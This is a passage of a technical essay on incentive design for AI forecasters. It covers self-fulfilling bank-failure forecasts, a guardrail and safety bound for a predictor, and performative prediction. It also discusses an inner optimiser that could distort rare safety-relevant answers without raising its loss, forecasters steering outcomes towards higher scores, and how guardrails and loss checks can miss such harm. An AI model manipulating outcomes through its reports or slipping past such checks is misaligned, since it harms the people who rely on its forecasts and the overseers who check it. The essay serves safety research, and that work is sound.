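The question fixes $q$, and the predictor chooses only $a$. Every answer in the table has zero loss, so the predictor gains nothing from the greater certainty that follows a report of 1. In the earlier design, where an estimator took the published report as an input, the forecaster chose $q$ and could influence the target.

A separate program, the scaffold, decides what to publish. It looks for a self-consistent report by solving

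$$q = Q(\text{failure} \mid do(\text{report} = q)),$$

where $Q$ is the predictor's answer. For this bank it finds 0.8. If several reports qualify, the scaffold chooses by explicit criteria that people can audit. No learning signal may pass from the published number back into the predictor.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the same kind of training question and acknowledge that answering such counterfactuals accurately is still an open problem. One reason, which Heitzig (2026) gives in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, is that only the report actually made can be compared with an outcome.

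In the bank example, suppose the dataset shows that the bank failed in 20% of sealed weeks and in 35% of weeks when an earlier forecaster published 0.2. These rates are consistent with depositors running with a probability equal to the report, but they fit equally well if depositors run 20% of the time whenever any forecast is published. If the posterior gives both explanations equal weight, the answer to "what if 0.8 is published?" is 0.575, and the scaffold publishes 0.44. The first explanation is the correct one, so the true risk is then 0.53. The predictor has matched its target exactly but still misjudged the effect of its report, even though it had no incentive to make this error.

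Bengio and colleagues assume that future events follow the same mechanisms as past ones. They also suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes, and adding the results to the dataset. This could teach the predictor that forecasts have effects, but not how these depositors behave. To learn that, the predictor would need data from weeks with a variety of published reports.

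Heitzig also objects to questions that assume nobody will read the answer, because the answer describes the wrong world once somebody has read it. The objection is fair for the counterfactual oracle's report of 0.2, but it does not apply to questions about do(report = $q$), which assume that people read $q$.

### Neutrality as a symmetry

Bengio and colleagues add a mathematical version of the ban on consequence-dependent signals, which is a rule for people who write training code. Let $\sigma$ be a shuffle of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, and let $\sigma Q$ be the predictor that answers each question as $Q$ answers its shuffled counterpart. The objective is invariant if $J(\sigma Q) = J(Q)$ for every such shuffle. The training process is invariant if a step from one predictor to another is always exactly as likely as the step between their shuffled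 counterparts. Training that favoured heads in a future toss of a fair coin would not be invariant. They prove that the posterior itself is invariant, using the fact that a shuffle changes neither the prior nor the dataset.

In the main example, a marker moves one step left or right at a time. If the predictor publishes a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the true probability. A predictor could therefore steer the marker to position 5 by forecasting that steps towards 5 are more likely than steps away from it, whichever side the marker is on. The mirror-image shuffle rules this out, because an invariant predictor would have to steer just as strongly towards −5. It does not rule out steering towards 0, which is its own mirror image.

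For the bank, exchanging failure and survival is not an admissible shuffle, because survival is four times as likely as failure when nobody reads the report. An admissible shuffle would have to exchange failure with an equally likely part of survival, such as survival in a week when two coins both land heads. The strength of the protection therefore depends on whether the predictor's questions can describe such contrived events. Bengio and colleagues mention this as a critical caveat but do not analyse it.

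They argue, without a full proof, that an objective that rewards particular consequences breaks the symmetry. Exactly how the coding rule relates to the symmetry is still an open question. Ordinary training may not have the symmetry even when the objective treats a pattern of answers and a shuffled version of it alike, because a neural network can learn one more easily than the other.

### The safety bound

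Even if nothing rewards influence, training could produce a predictor whose errors cause harm. To limit this, the designers specify a harmful event $H$, and a guardrail withholds a prediction if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of $H$ by at least $\alpha$ compared with withholding it. (The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log(p/(1-p))$.) If $H$ is the failure of the original bank, publishing 0.8 raises its log-odds by about 2.8, so a guardrail with a threshold of $\alpha = 1$ would withhold the forecast.

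A predictor is dangerous if, with the guardrail in place, its releases together raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a limit $A_{\text{safe}}$. This test uses the posterior's probabilities, so a predictor cannot pass by underestimating the harm.

Bengio and colleagues then sort predictors into loss bands, each containing predictors with nearly the same value of $J$. Their bound has two factors:

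- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, when the network's parameters are still random.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction, in any band and at any step.

The theorem states that at every training step $t$,

$$\nu_t\{Q : Q \text{ is dangerous}\} \le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}},$$

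where $\nu_t$ is the distribution of predictors at that step. The proof is short. In each band, the dangerous fraction is at most $C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}$, so the average over the bands is too. For example, if at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in any band before training, and training makes the fraction at most a thousand times larger, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most 0.001.

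| Part of the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The product bounds the probability of a dangerous predictor | Proved, given a finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ |
| Dangerous predictors are rare in every loss band | Argued |
| Training does not make them much more common | Argued from consequence-invariant training |
| The posterior's own guarded releases stay within $A_{\text{safe}}$ | Assumed |

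Consequence-invariant training gives us reason to expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small, because without a signal about consequences, nothing directly pushes training towards predictors that cause $H$. The proof of the inequality doesn't use this property. Some finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ always exists if there are finitely many bands and training never reaches a predictor that had zero probability at the start. But the product may still exceed 1, so knowing that a finite value exists tells us little.

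The last row of the table matters because the predictor's target must be safe. If many individually acceptable forecasts add up to serious harm, even a predictor that matches the posterior exactly is dangerous. If the posterior is safe and the predictor converges to it, a simpler argument shows that the predictor is safe in the limit, without any assumption about $C_{\text{bad}}$. The bound is needed for the imperfect predictors that training produces before it converges.

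### Many errors from one mistake

The case for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ applies only to harms that require many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users for the harm to occur. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, a fraction $10^{-20000}$ of predictors would make all 10,000 errors. They stress that the number is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

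Without independence, the fraction could be far larger. Let $H$ be the failure of at least 30 out of 100 banks like the original one, and suppose that a predictor wrongly models depositors as ignoring forecasts. It outputs 0.2 whatever the report, so the scaffold publishes 0.2 for every bank and the guardrail detects no added risk. Each bank's true risk rises to 0.35. If the banks fail independently, the probability of $H$ rises from about 1% to about 88%. The same modelling error makes all hundred predictions wrong in the same direction. If one in a hundred predictors in some loss band has this error, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is at least 0.01.

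Such a broad mistake should also raise the loss, and further training would tend to correct it. However, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band, so a high-loss band full of them weakens the theorem even after training has left that band. An appendix gives a finer bound that weights each band by the probability that training is in it. This bound requires further assumptions about the geometry of the bands, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors could stop being rare if harmful errors barely affect the loss.

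Sampling random networks is not enough to measure $R_{\text{shell}}$, because almost none of them would predict well enough to fall into a low-loss band. The paper suggests searching narrow bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

### Inner optimisers

An inner optimiser is a trained network that itself pursues an objective, possibly one that differs from its training objective. Training for accurate prediction might produce such a network even if it never rewards influence. Bengio and colleagues reply that the bound applies to dangerous predictors regardless of what makes them dangerous. To sustain $H$, an inner optimiser would have to distort many safety-relevant answers consistently, which would increase its loss. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes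 long plans harder to carry out.

This reply moves the problem into $C_{\text{bad}}$. Training selects for competence, so if the networks that predict best also tend to contain general-purpose planning, that selection could favour dangerous predictors. Bengio and colleagues recognise this possibility and expect the correlation to be weak, but they have not measured it.

The loss also does not reliably reveal rare distortions. The design gives safety-relevant questions a minimum share of training, but a network that distorted one in a million of its answers to them would have almost the same average loss as an honest network. Only an exact match with the posterior rules out such distortions, and no finite amount of training guarantees an exact match. The path criterion does not rule them out either, because the diagram represents what training selects for, and the network may have acquired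 a different objective.

### Later datasets

Developers will eventually want to train on newer data, including outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. Bengio and colleagues allow such outcomes into a larger dataset for a later training run. They argue that the current predictor still gains nothing by influencing future data, because its own run uses only the fixed dataset.

The graph supports this reply as long as each run has its own score. The path earlier predictor → report → failure → later dataset → later score does not pass through the earlier run's score. But developers routinely judge designs by how they performed after release. If they try several designs and keep the one whose successors reach the lowest loss, they are selecting on the later score, and may then favour designs whose forecasts make the world easier to predict. The ideal objective would not reward this, since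 its minimum is zero for every dataset, but a network of limited size may come closer to that minimum on easier data. A rule against consequence-dependent selection therefore has to cover how developers choose designs over the years as well as the code for a single run.

The new dataset must also record what the system published. Otherwise a later predictor would mistake the failure rate after a published forecast for the bank's ordinary risk, as the estimator trained on published weeks did.

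### Exclusions and early tests

The safety argument covers only harm that comes from a single predictor's own misalignment. It does not cover misuse, errors due to limited data or computation, a prior or dataset that someone designed to produce harm, or agents built on top of the predictor. It also leaves out interactions between several predictors, which can matter, as they did for the bank's two counterfactual oracles. The design does not start from an existing language model, although Bengio and colleagues think that fine-tuning one could provide useful evidence.

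Their paper reports no experiments. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested a related property in seven current language models that had not had this training. The test compares the probability a model gives directly for an event with the probability calculated by averaging over possible explanations, using the model's own probabilities. For the two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the mean difference was less than two percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

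The models nearly always passed a similar check on questions about interventions, but the comparison included only five such items, each with a table of the necessary counts. None concerned the effect of a model's own report, so the experiment does not test the safety argument. It is more relevant to accuracy, because in every model larger inconsistencies tended to accompany larger errors. Such a check can be run without knowing the outcomes, so it could help flag unreliable answers about reports that nobody has published. It would miss answers that are consistent but wrong, such as the 0.575 for the bank.

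## Influence that remains without an incentive

A forecaster that gains nothing from a bank's failure can still cause it. The predictor trained on fixed records has no instrumental control incentive on the failure, but if the operators publish the self-consistent report of 0.8, the risk of failure rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Removing the incentive may change which report the forecaster gives, but depositors can still react to that report.

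### Side effects and proxies

Everitt and colleagues deliberately exclude side effects from the instrumental control incentive. One example is the forecaster whose score depends on a separately trained estimate of 0.2. Its only optimal report is 0.2, and publishing that report raises the risk of failure to 0.35. It would give the same report if depositors ignored it, so the extra 0.15 is a side effect. Carey describes a recommender with the same problem. The videos users already prefer to click on may also be the persuasive ones, so a system that only serves existing tastes may change them.

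Such effects are common outside toy models. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that risk models in courts, hospitals and schools are in practice interventions, although developers mostly benchmark them on predictive accuracy. The size of the effect varies. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, a data-driven advising protocol raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, while an observational study of Wisconsin's dropout warning system suggested weak or no effects. A model that predicts who will drop out can affect graduation without having an incentive to do so, because advisers act on its predictions.

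A side effect can also be as large as if the forecaster had been aiming at it. One way this can happen is through the proxies that Carey and colleagues warn about. Suppose that operators who worry about failures change the question, and ask the forecaster whether depositors will run. Let depositors run with probability $0.15 + 0.8q$ after a report of $q$. The failure now has no path to the score. The expected loss is

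$$0.15 + 0.5q - 0.6q^2,$$

which is lowest at a report of 1. Depositors then run with probability 0.95, and the bank fails with probability 0.91. With these depositors, a forecaster scored on the failure itself would also report 1, so the change of question has achieved nothing.

The diagram still shows an incentive to control the run. The amount of harm the proxy does depends on the functions in the model. If the central bank lent freely to any bank facing a run, the forecaster would have the same incentive to cause runs, but few banks would fail because of them.

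### Impact incentives

Carey's thesis defines a concept that covers side effects as well as deliberate control. Choose a baseline policy $\pi'$, a distance $\delta$ between values of a variable $W$, and a threshold $c$. There is an impact incentive on $W$ if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\delta\left(W^{\pi}(\varepsilon),\, W^{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\right)\right] > c,$$

where $W^{\pi}(\varepsilon)$ is the value of $W$ under policy $\pi$ when chance is in state $\varepsilon$. (As printed, the definition admits only variables that the decision cannot affect. That must be a slip, since no policy has any impact on those.) The instrumental control incentive concerns whether an effect on $W$ matters to utility. The impact incentive concerns only whether optimal behaviour makes $W$ different from what it would have been.

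For the original bank, let the distance be 1 if the bank fails under exactly one of the two policies and 0 otherwise. The average distance is then the share of weeks in which the choice of policy determines whether the bank fails. The table compares three forecasters with two baselines. One baseline always leads to a published report of 0, which sets off no runs, and the other always leads to a report of 0.8.

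| Forecaster | Published report | Instrumental control incentive on failure | Distance from baseline of 0 | Distance from baseline of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored on its published forecasts | 1 | yes | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Scored against an estimate of 0.2 | 0.2 | no | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Trained on fixed records, self-consistent report published | 0.8 | no | 0.60 | 0 |

The third forecaster has four times the impact of the second when impact is measured from a baseline of 0, although neither has an incentive to control the failure. The second has more impact than the first when the baseline is 0.8. The concept of impact is therefore only as informative as the baseline. For a bank, the natural baseline is a week without a forecast, which in this model is the same as a report of 0.

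A single-decision diagram admits an impact incentive on $W$ if and only if $W$ and at least one utility node are both descendants of the decision. $W$ need not lie on a path from the decision to utility, as it must for an instrumental control incentive. If $W$ is not a descendant, every policy gives it the same value. If no utility node is a descendant, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, whose distance from itself is zero. To show that the condition is sufficient, Carey reuses the copying model, with both $W$ and the utility node copying the decision. The only optimal policy chooses 1, so $W$ is 1, whereas $W$ is 0 under a baseline that chooses 0.

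The criterion is easy to satisfy for forecasters, because the score must depend on the report to give the forecaster a reason to be accurate. The diagram therefore admits an impact incentive on everything downstream of the published report, including the run, the failure and the sales of newspapers that print the forecast. Of the designs considered so far, only one that keeps every report sealed avoids such incentives.

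A designer could instead penalise impact. Carey points out that such a penalty, known as an impact measure, gives the system an instrumental control incentive on the very variable it is supposed to protect, because the system now gains by keeping that variable near its baseline. Suppose that the forecaster scored against an estimate of 0.2 also pays 0.2 times the distance from the baseline of 0. Its expected loss, leaving out a constant, is

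$$(q - 0.2)^2 + 0.2 \times 0.75q,$$

and its best report falls from 0.2 to 0.125. The bank's risk of failure falls from 0.35 to 0.29, but the forecaster achieves this by telling depositors that the bank is safer than it is.

Carey recommends path-specific objectives when the worry is deliberate manipulation, and impact measures when designers know how the variable should behave and want to prevent any deviation, whoever causes it. A penalty for every failure would be an impact measure. If a rumour had already started a run, the penalty would give the forecaster a reason to publish a reassuring number instead of a forecast, which some regulators might welcome.

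The distance is hard to measure because nobody observes the same week both with and without a report, a problem Farquhar and colleagues also faced with their default outcomes. Carey notes that comparing the distributions of $W$ under the two policies avoids this problem. Experiments can estimate these distributions, but the comparison is less sensitive. If publication ruined as many banks as it saved, the failure rate would stay the same and the measured impact would be zero.

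### Drift under retraining

Influence can also build up over successive models. Suppose that operators fit a first model to weeks without any forecast, and it reports 0.2. They publish this report for a year, fit a second model to that year's outcomes, publish its report for a year, and so on. Each model reports the failure rate in its data, so

$$q_{t+1} = 0.2 + 0.75q_t, \qquad q_t = 0.8 - 0.6 \times 0.75^t.$$

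| Retrainings | Published report | Failure risk while it is public | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.261 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.255 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.242 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.175 |
| Limit | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.160 |

The bank's risk quadruples from 0.2, although every model is simply fitted to its data. As with the predictor trained on fixed records, no model's report can affect its own training score by influencing whether the bank fails, so no step has an instrumental control incentive. A developer who watched only the loss would see it rise slightly and then fall by more than a third, and would probably conclude that the forecasts were improving.

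Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study this procedure under the name of repeated risk minimisation. Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of the data when a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use, and let $\ell$ be the loss. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(\theta, z).$$

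A model is performatively optimal if it minimises $\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(\theta, z)$, where changing the model also changes the data. For the bank, the stable report is the self-consistent 0.8 and the optimal one is 1. Perdomo and colleagues note that neither property implies the other. Retraining searches for a stable model because each fit treats its data as fixed, while a forecaster that maximises the score it will get after publication searches for an optimal one.

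*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the condition for convergence as

$$\epsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

The sensitivity $\epsilon$ limits how far the data distribution moves per unit change in the model. The constant $\gamma$ is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the gradient of the loss changes with the model or the data. If the condition holds, retraining converges to a unique stable point. For squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so $\epsilon$ has to be below 1. The bank's $\epsilon$ is 0.75, and each retraining removes a quarter of the report's remaining distance to the stable point, 0.8. After fifteen retrainings, the report is within 0.01 of that point.

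If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose a bank survives if and only if the regulator rescues it, which happens with probability equal to the reported probability of failure. The first model reports 1, and every bank survives. The second, trained on those survivals, reports 0, and every bank fails. The third reports 1 again. In this example, $\epsilon$ is exactly 1. The condition is also hard to meet for a neural network, because its loss is not generally convex in its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reformulates the problem so that the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its parameters, which fits the case of a bank whose depositors see only the published number.

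Retraining can also undo a forecast's benefit. For the earlier regulator, whose less reliable rescues gave a failure probability of $0.9 - 0.8q$, a first report of 0.9 lowers the risk to 0.18. The next model therefore reports 0.18, the regulator does less, and the risk rises to 0.76. The reports eventually settle at 0.5, which leaves the bank much more likely to fail than it was after the first report.

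One remedy is to fit the predictor each time to a quantity that publishing the forecast does not change. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) considers a predictor of what would happen if the system were not deployed. Under suitable conditions, one can re-estimate that outcome by combining records from deployment with earlier data on the other variables, and refitting then leaves the predictor roughly unchanged. In the bank example, records from weeks with a published forecast show failure rates of 0.95 after a run and 0.2 without one, and older records show that depositors do not run when there is no forecast. Combining the two gives an estimated failure rate of 0.2 in every round. This stops the drift, but each published report still has its side effect.

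Another remedy, which Bengio and colleagues allow, is to record the published number in the dataset for a later training run. But this only makes the bank's risk reach 0.8 sooner, because a model that had learned exactly how depositors react would bring it there at once. The bank ends up with that risk as long as operators insist that the published number be accurate after publication.

### Several accurate reports

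The original bank has only one self-consistent report. Suppose instead that depositors never run after a report of 0.5 or less and always run after a higher one. Published reports of 0.2 and 0.95 are then both exactly right, because nobody runs after the first and everybody runs after the second.

Accuracy cannot settle which of the two reports to publish, so the choice depends on other factors. The Brier score favours 0.95, which has an expected loss of 0.0475, compared with 0.16 for a report of 0.2. Under retraining, the report depends on the initial conditions. A series of models that starts from quiet weeks keeps reporting 0.2, while one that starts during a panic keeps reporting 0.95. If a program searches for a self-consistent report, the one it finds may depend on where the search starts. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to manipulate any such rule to bring about outcomes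 it favours.

Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the scaffold, whose audited criteria may include calibration on the fixed dataset, results of fixed evaluations, and the predictor's own estimates of harm. If the harm is bank failure, the scaffold would publish 0.2. This is a choice between outcomes, and Bengio and colleagues accept that the scaffold has goals about outcomes, as long as people can inspect them.

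A self-consistent report always exists if the reaction to reports is continuous, a result that Heitzig traces to work by economists in 1954, but there may be none if the reaction jumps. In that case, Bengio and colleagues suggest a report that is nearly self-consistent. Suppose that a regulator rescues the bank exactly when the report exceeds 0.5, and that the bank fails with probability 0.1 if rescued and 0.9 otherwise. On the grid of hundredths, the closest report is 0.5, which differs from the resulting risk by 0.4, while 0.51 differs by 0.41. The rule therefore selects 0.5 and the bank probably fails, though a report of 0.51 would probably have saved it. Auditing the rule alone would not reveal this, so auditors also have to look at the predicted harm.

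### Answering with a set

Heitzig proposes to remove the choice by reporting a set of probabilities. Let $f(C)$ be the probability of failure if the operators publish the set $C$, and $f(\emptyset)$ the probability if they publish nothing. Requiring only that $f(C)$ belong to $C$ would still leave somebody to choose between $\{0.2\}$ and $\{0.95\}$, because both satisfy that condition for the depositors with a threshold at 0.5.

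The stronger condition considers readers who narrow the answer down and act on only part of it. A set is strongly self-consistent if

$$C = \{f(C') : C' \subseteq C\}.$$

The set then contains exactly the probabilities that some way of narrowing it would bring about. A larger $C$ has more subsets, so the right side cannot shrink as $C$ grows. By the Knaster-Tarski theorem, a smallest strongly self-consistent set therefore exists, and Heitzig proposes to report it.

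To find it for this bank, suppose that depositors react to the largest number in the set:

1. Start with the empty set. Its only subset is itself, and without a forecast the bank fails with probability 0.2. The new set is $\{0.2\}$.
2. The subsets of $\{0.2\}$ are the empty set and $\{0.2\}$ itself. Both lead to a probability of 0.2, so the set no longer changes and the answer is $\{0.2\}$.

The set $\{0.95\}$ fails the stronger condition because it does not contain 0.2, the risk if readers disregard the answer altogether.

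The smallest set can leave out some self-consistent reports, so Heitzig also offers an even-handed version, which is the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains all of them and the risk without a forecast. Here it is $\{0.2, 0.95\}$. But depositors who react to the larger number will run when they read it, and the bank will fail with probability 0.95, so the report brings about the worse of the two possibilities even though it treats them alike.

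If the answer has to be an interval, the smallest one runs from the risk without a forecast to the self-consistent report reached by feeding each answer back in as the next report. This holds when reactions are continuous and never fall as the report rises, and when the reaction to a range of values always lies within the range of reactions to the single values in it. For the original bank, the interval runs from 0.2 to 0.8, the same range that retraining covers. The resulting risk depends on which part of the interval depositors act on. It is 0.35 if they act on the bottom, 0.575 if they act on the midpoint, and 0.8 if they act on the top.

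Heitzig accepts this influence, on the grounds that people consult an oracle in order to be moved by what they learn. The aim is only to leave the system nothing to select. But the answer can still depend heavily on a small error. In Heitzig's main example, a founder asks whether her start-up will succeed, and investors read the answer too. Reports of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are all self-consistent, but a report slightly below 0.8 leads down towards 0.1 and one slightly above it leads up towards 0.9. Under the interval rule, an estimated chance without a forecast of 0.79 would give an answer from 0.1 to 0.79, while an estimate of 0.81 would give one from 0.81 to 0.9. (With the reaction that Heitzig actually assumes, ambiguity unsettles the founder, the condition on ranges fails, and the smallest set without the restriction to intervals breaks into a solid range and scattered points.)

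Heitzig offers the smallest set as a criterion for the scaffold's choice, while noting that the scaffold of Bengio and colleagues releases a single output. For the bank with a threshold at 0.5, the smallest set and a preference for less harm both lead to 0.2. The two criteria can give different results when the worse outcome is more likely without a forecast, as it is for the founder, whose chance of success without one is 0.4. The smallest set then leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, whereas a scaffold that counted the start-up's failure as a harm would publish 0.9, which would also be accurate. When accurate reports differ this much in their consequences, it seems better for accountable people to choose openly between them than to use a neutral rule whose result depends on the starting point.

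## Whether the diagram describes the system that training produces

The criteria describe policies that are optimal for a stated utility. A trained network may not be optimal for that utility and may not even pursue it. Whether a conclusion drawn from the diagram also holds for the network depends on which choice the diagram treats as the decision, which policies the training algorithm can find, and what the network has learned to pursue.

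### Where the decision sits

Suppose a forecaster reports every Monday on a different bank, each like the original, and news travels slowly, so depositors run with a probability equal to last week's report. The scorer grades each report against the same week's outcome.

If the decision is a single report and the utility is that week's score, the graph is

last week's report → run → failure → score ← this week's report.

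This week's report comes too late to affect this week's bank, so the forecaster has no instrumental control incentive on that bank's failure. If its last report was $q$, its best report now is $0.2 + 0.75q$. Reports chosen this way rise to 0.8 and stay there.

Now let the decision be the developers' choice among several networks, and let the utility be the average score over a year of use. The graph becomes

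choice of network → reports → runs → failures → yearly score, together with reports → yearly score.

The graph now has a path through the failures. As in the earlier choice between checkpoints, developers who choose by the yearly score will keep a network that always reports 1 over one that always reports 0.8. The depositors and the scoring rule are the same in both graphs.

Training lies between these two levels, and the decision there is the setting of the network's parameters. If the developers train on old records, the parameters cannot affect the data, so the diagram has no path through the failures. If they continue training while the network is in use, its reports affect the outcomes it later learns from, so the diagram has an arrow from the parameters to the later data and admits the incentive. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a synthesis of research on performative prediction,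 calls this dependence of the data on the parameters a distribution map.

Designers who check only the single report would approve this forecaster. They also need to check every later stage where someone compares scores and keeps the best scorer.

### Finding the decisions by experiment

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose identifying decisions by experiment instead of leaving them to the modeller's judgement. Roughly, they count as an agent any system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would be the same size even if the pipe were wider.

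A mechanised causal graph represents adaptation by giving every ordinary variable a second node, its mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its parents. In the bank example, the run's mechanism is the depositors' habits, and the report's mechanism is the forecaster's policy. Arrows between mechanisms show which of them adapt to which others.

Intervening on a mechanism differs from intervening on its variable. If we force a bank run in a single week, after the forecaster has finished learning, its policy stays the same. Its policy can adapt if we permanently change the depositors' habits and let the forecaster learn again.

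In the paper's main example, a mouse chooses between a square on its left and one on its right. The ground is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.7 and going left with probability 0.3. If the experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will start going left. This is why there is an arrow from the mechanism for the cheese's position to the mouse's policy.

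The full procedure has four steps:

1. Hold everything fixed except two nodes, vary one of them, and draw an arrow if the other responds. Repeat this for every pair.
2. For each arrow between mechanisms, check whether the response continues when the first mechanism's variable no longer affects anything downstream. If it does, the system cares about that variable for its own sake.
3. Check whether the response stops when the second mechanism's variable no longer affects anything downstream. If it does, that variable was adapting for the sake of its consequences.
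4. If an arrow passes both checks, label the first variable a utility and the second a decision.

The original bank forecaster is scored on its published reports. A deposit guarantee that halves the chance of a run changes its best report from 1 to 0.05, so its policy responds to the depositors' habits. That response would stop if runs no longer affected the bank, so the run has only instrumental value for the forecaster. The policy also responds to changes in the scoring rule, and that response would stop if the report reached neither the depositors nor the scorer. The procedure therefore labels the report a decision and the score a utility.

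The third step keeps the procedure from misclassifying programs that simply compute a self-consistent report as agents. Such a program changes its report from 0.8 to 0.32 under the same guarantee, as an adapting agent might, but it would still track the bank's risk if its report had no effect on anything. The procedure therefore does not label its report a decision.

Kenton and colleagues also use adaptation to decide whether a trained network is an agent by itself or only together with its training process. A network with fixed parameters that always reports 1 will still report 1 after the guarantee, whereas retraining would produce a different report. By their definition, a reinforcement learning system together with its training process is an agent, but the policy it has learned generally is not. They consider this important because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness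 from the process that created them.

#### What ordinary diagrams leave out

Mechanised graphs also show an ambiguity in the redesigned recommender that is rewarded for predicted clicks. If the designers fit the click model to past users' behaviour, those users' reactions to recommendations shape the model, which in turn shapes later recommendations. The ordinary diagram looks the same whether or not this happens. Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can trust graphical incentive analysis only when the mechanisms of all non-decision variables have no incoming arrows. Everitt and colleagues give a similar condition in their series on causal foundations.

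The bank estimator trained on weeks with a published report of 0.2 fails this condition. It gives 0.35, but would have given 0.275 if the guarantee had been in force. A forecaster scored against this estimate therefore adapts to the depositors' habits. Kenton and colleagues say one can interpret such adaptation as goal-directed influence. That interpretation seems too strong for this forecaster, because reporting anything other than 0.35 would worsen its score, and whether a run happens this week doesn't affect its score. The adaptation is better evidence of a contaminated target than of an attempt to cause runs.

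Their treatment of the actor-critic system is more convincing. The procedure finds two agents, an actor whose objective is a high rating from the critic and a critic whose objective is to match its ratings to the actual reward. The single-agent definition of an instrumental control incentive does not apply to a diagram with two agents. A coarser diagram treats them as one agent that maximises the reward, and the incentives on the state and the reward reappear in that diagram.

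#### Conditions for the experiment

The proof that the procedure recovers the right graph assumes that agents choose optimally after every intervention and that experimenters can set any variable to any deterministic function of its parents. Such interventions are possible in a simulation but not on real depositors. Kenton and colleagues work through their examples on paper.

The labels also depend on which variables the experimenters include. If they omit the score, the procedure labels the bank's failure a utility, as if the forecaster wanted the failure for its own sake. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that the procedure finds an agent in the mouse example with mechanism nodes but not in a version without them, even though the two are essentially the same causal model. It proposes a continuous measure that doesn't need these nodes. Carey, who hoped that mechanisms might settle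 which variables are decisions, concludes that the dependence on the choice of variables needs more research.

### Whether training finds the incentive

Even when the decision is in the right place, a training algorithm may miss a gain that an optimal forecaster could get. Suppose a network reports on the original bank, whose depositors react at once. After each week, ordinary gradient descent adjusts the report slightly in the direction that would have reduced the squared error on that week's outcome, and it treats that outcome as fixed. On average, the report drifts to 0.8, as it did under repeated retraining, even though a report of 1 would score better.

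Other algorithms reach different reports. The expected loss rises as the report increases to 0.35 and falls after that, so a search that only compares neighbouring reports can move towards lower or higher reports, depending on where it starts.

| Training method | Starting report | Final report | Failure probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps towards the outcome | any | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
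| Trying every report and keeping the best | any | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Comparing neighbouring reports | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Comparing neighbouring reports | 0.5 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

All four forecasters have the same diagram and scoring rule, and the model has an instrumental control incentive on failure. But only two of them give the optimal report of 1.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduces terms for these differences. The shift in the title is a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and experience, the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden. The learner pursues the incentive if it shows the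 behaviour. In these terms, gradient descent hides the bank forecaster's incentive.

#### Two small tests

Krueger and colleagues asked whether changing the training procedure, but not the performance measure, could reveal a hidden incentive. They used population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate.

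In one prediction test, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with a mean of zero, so the most accurate prediction is zero for both. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, its expected squared error rises by more than 0.25 at that step, but the other number has no variance at the next step and is easier to predict. Learners trained by gradient descent alone almost never exploited this, but learners trained with population-based training and a large population often did.

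The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward at the current step, but a learner that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The learners' objective was to maximise only the current reward, so they should have defected. They nearly always did so without population-based training, but they often cooperated when it was used, especially when the population was large and replacements were frequent.

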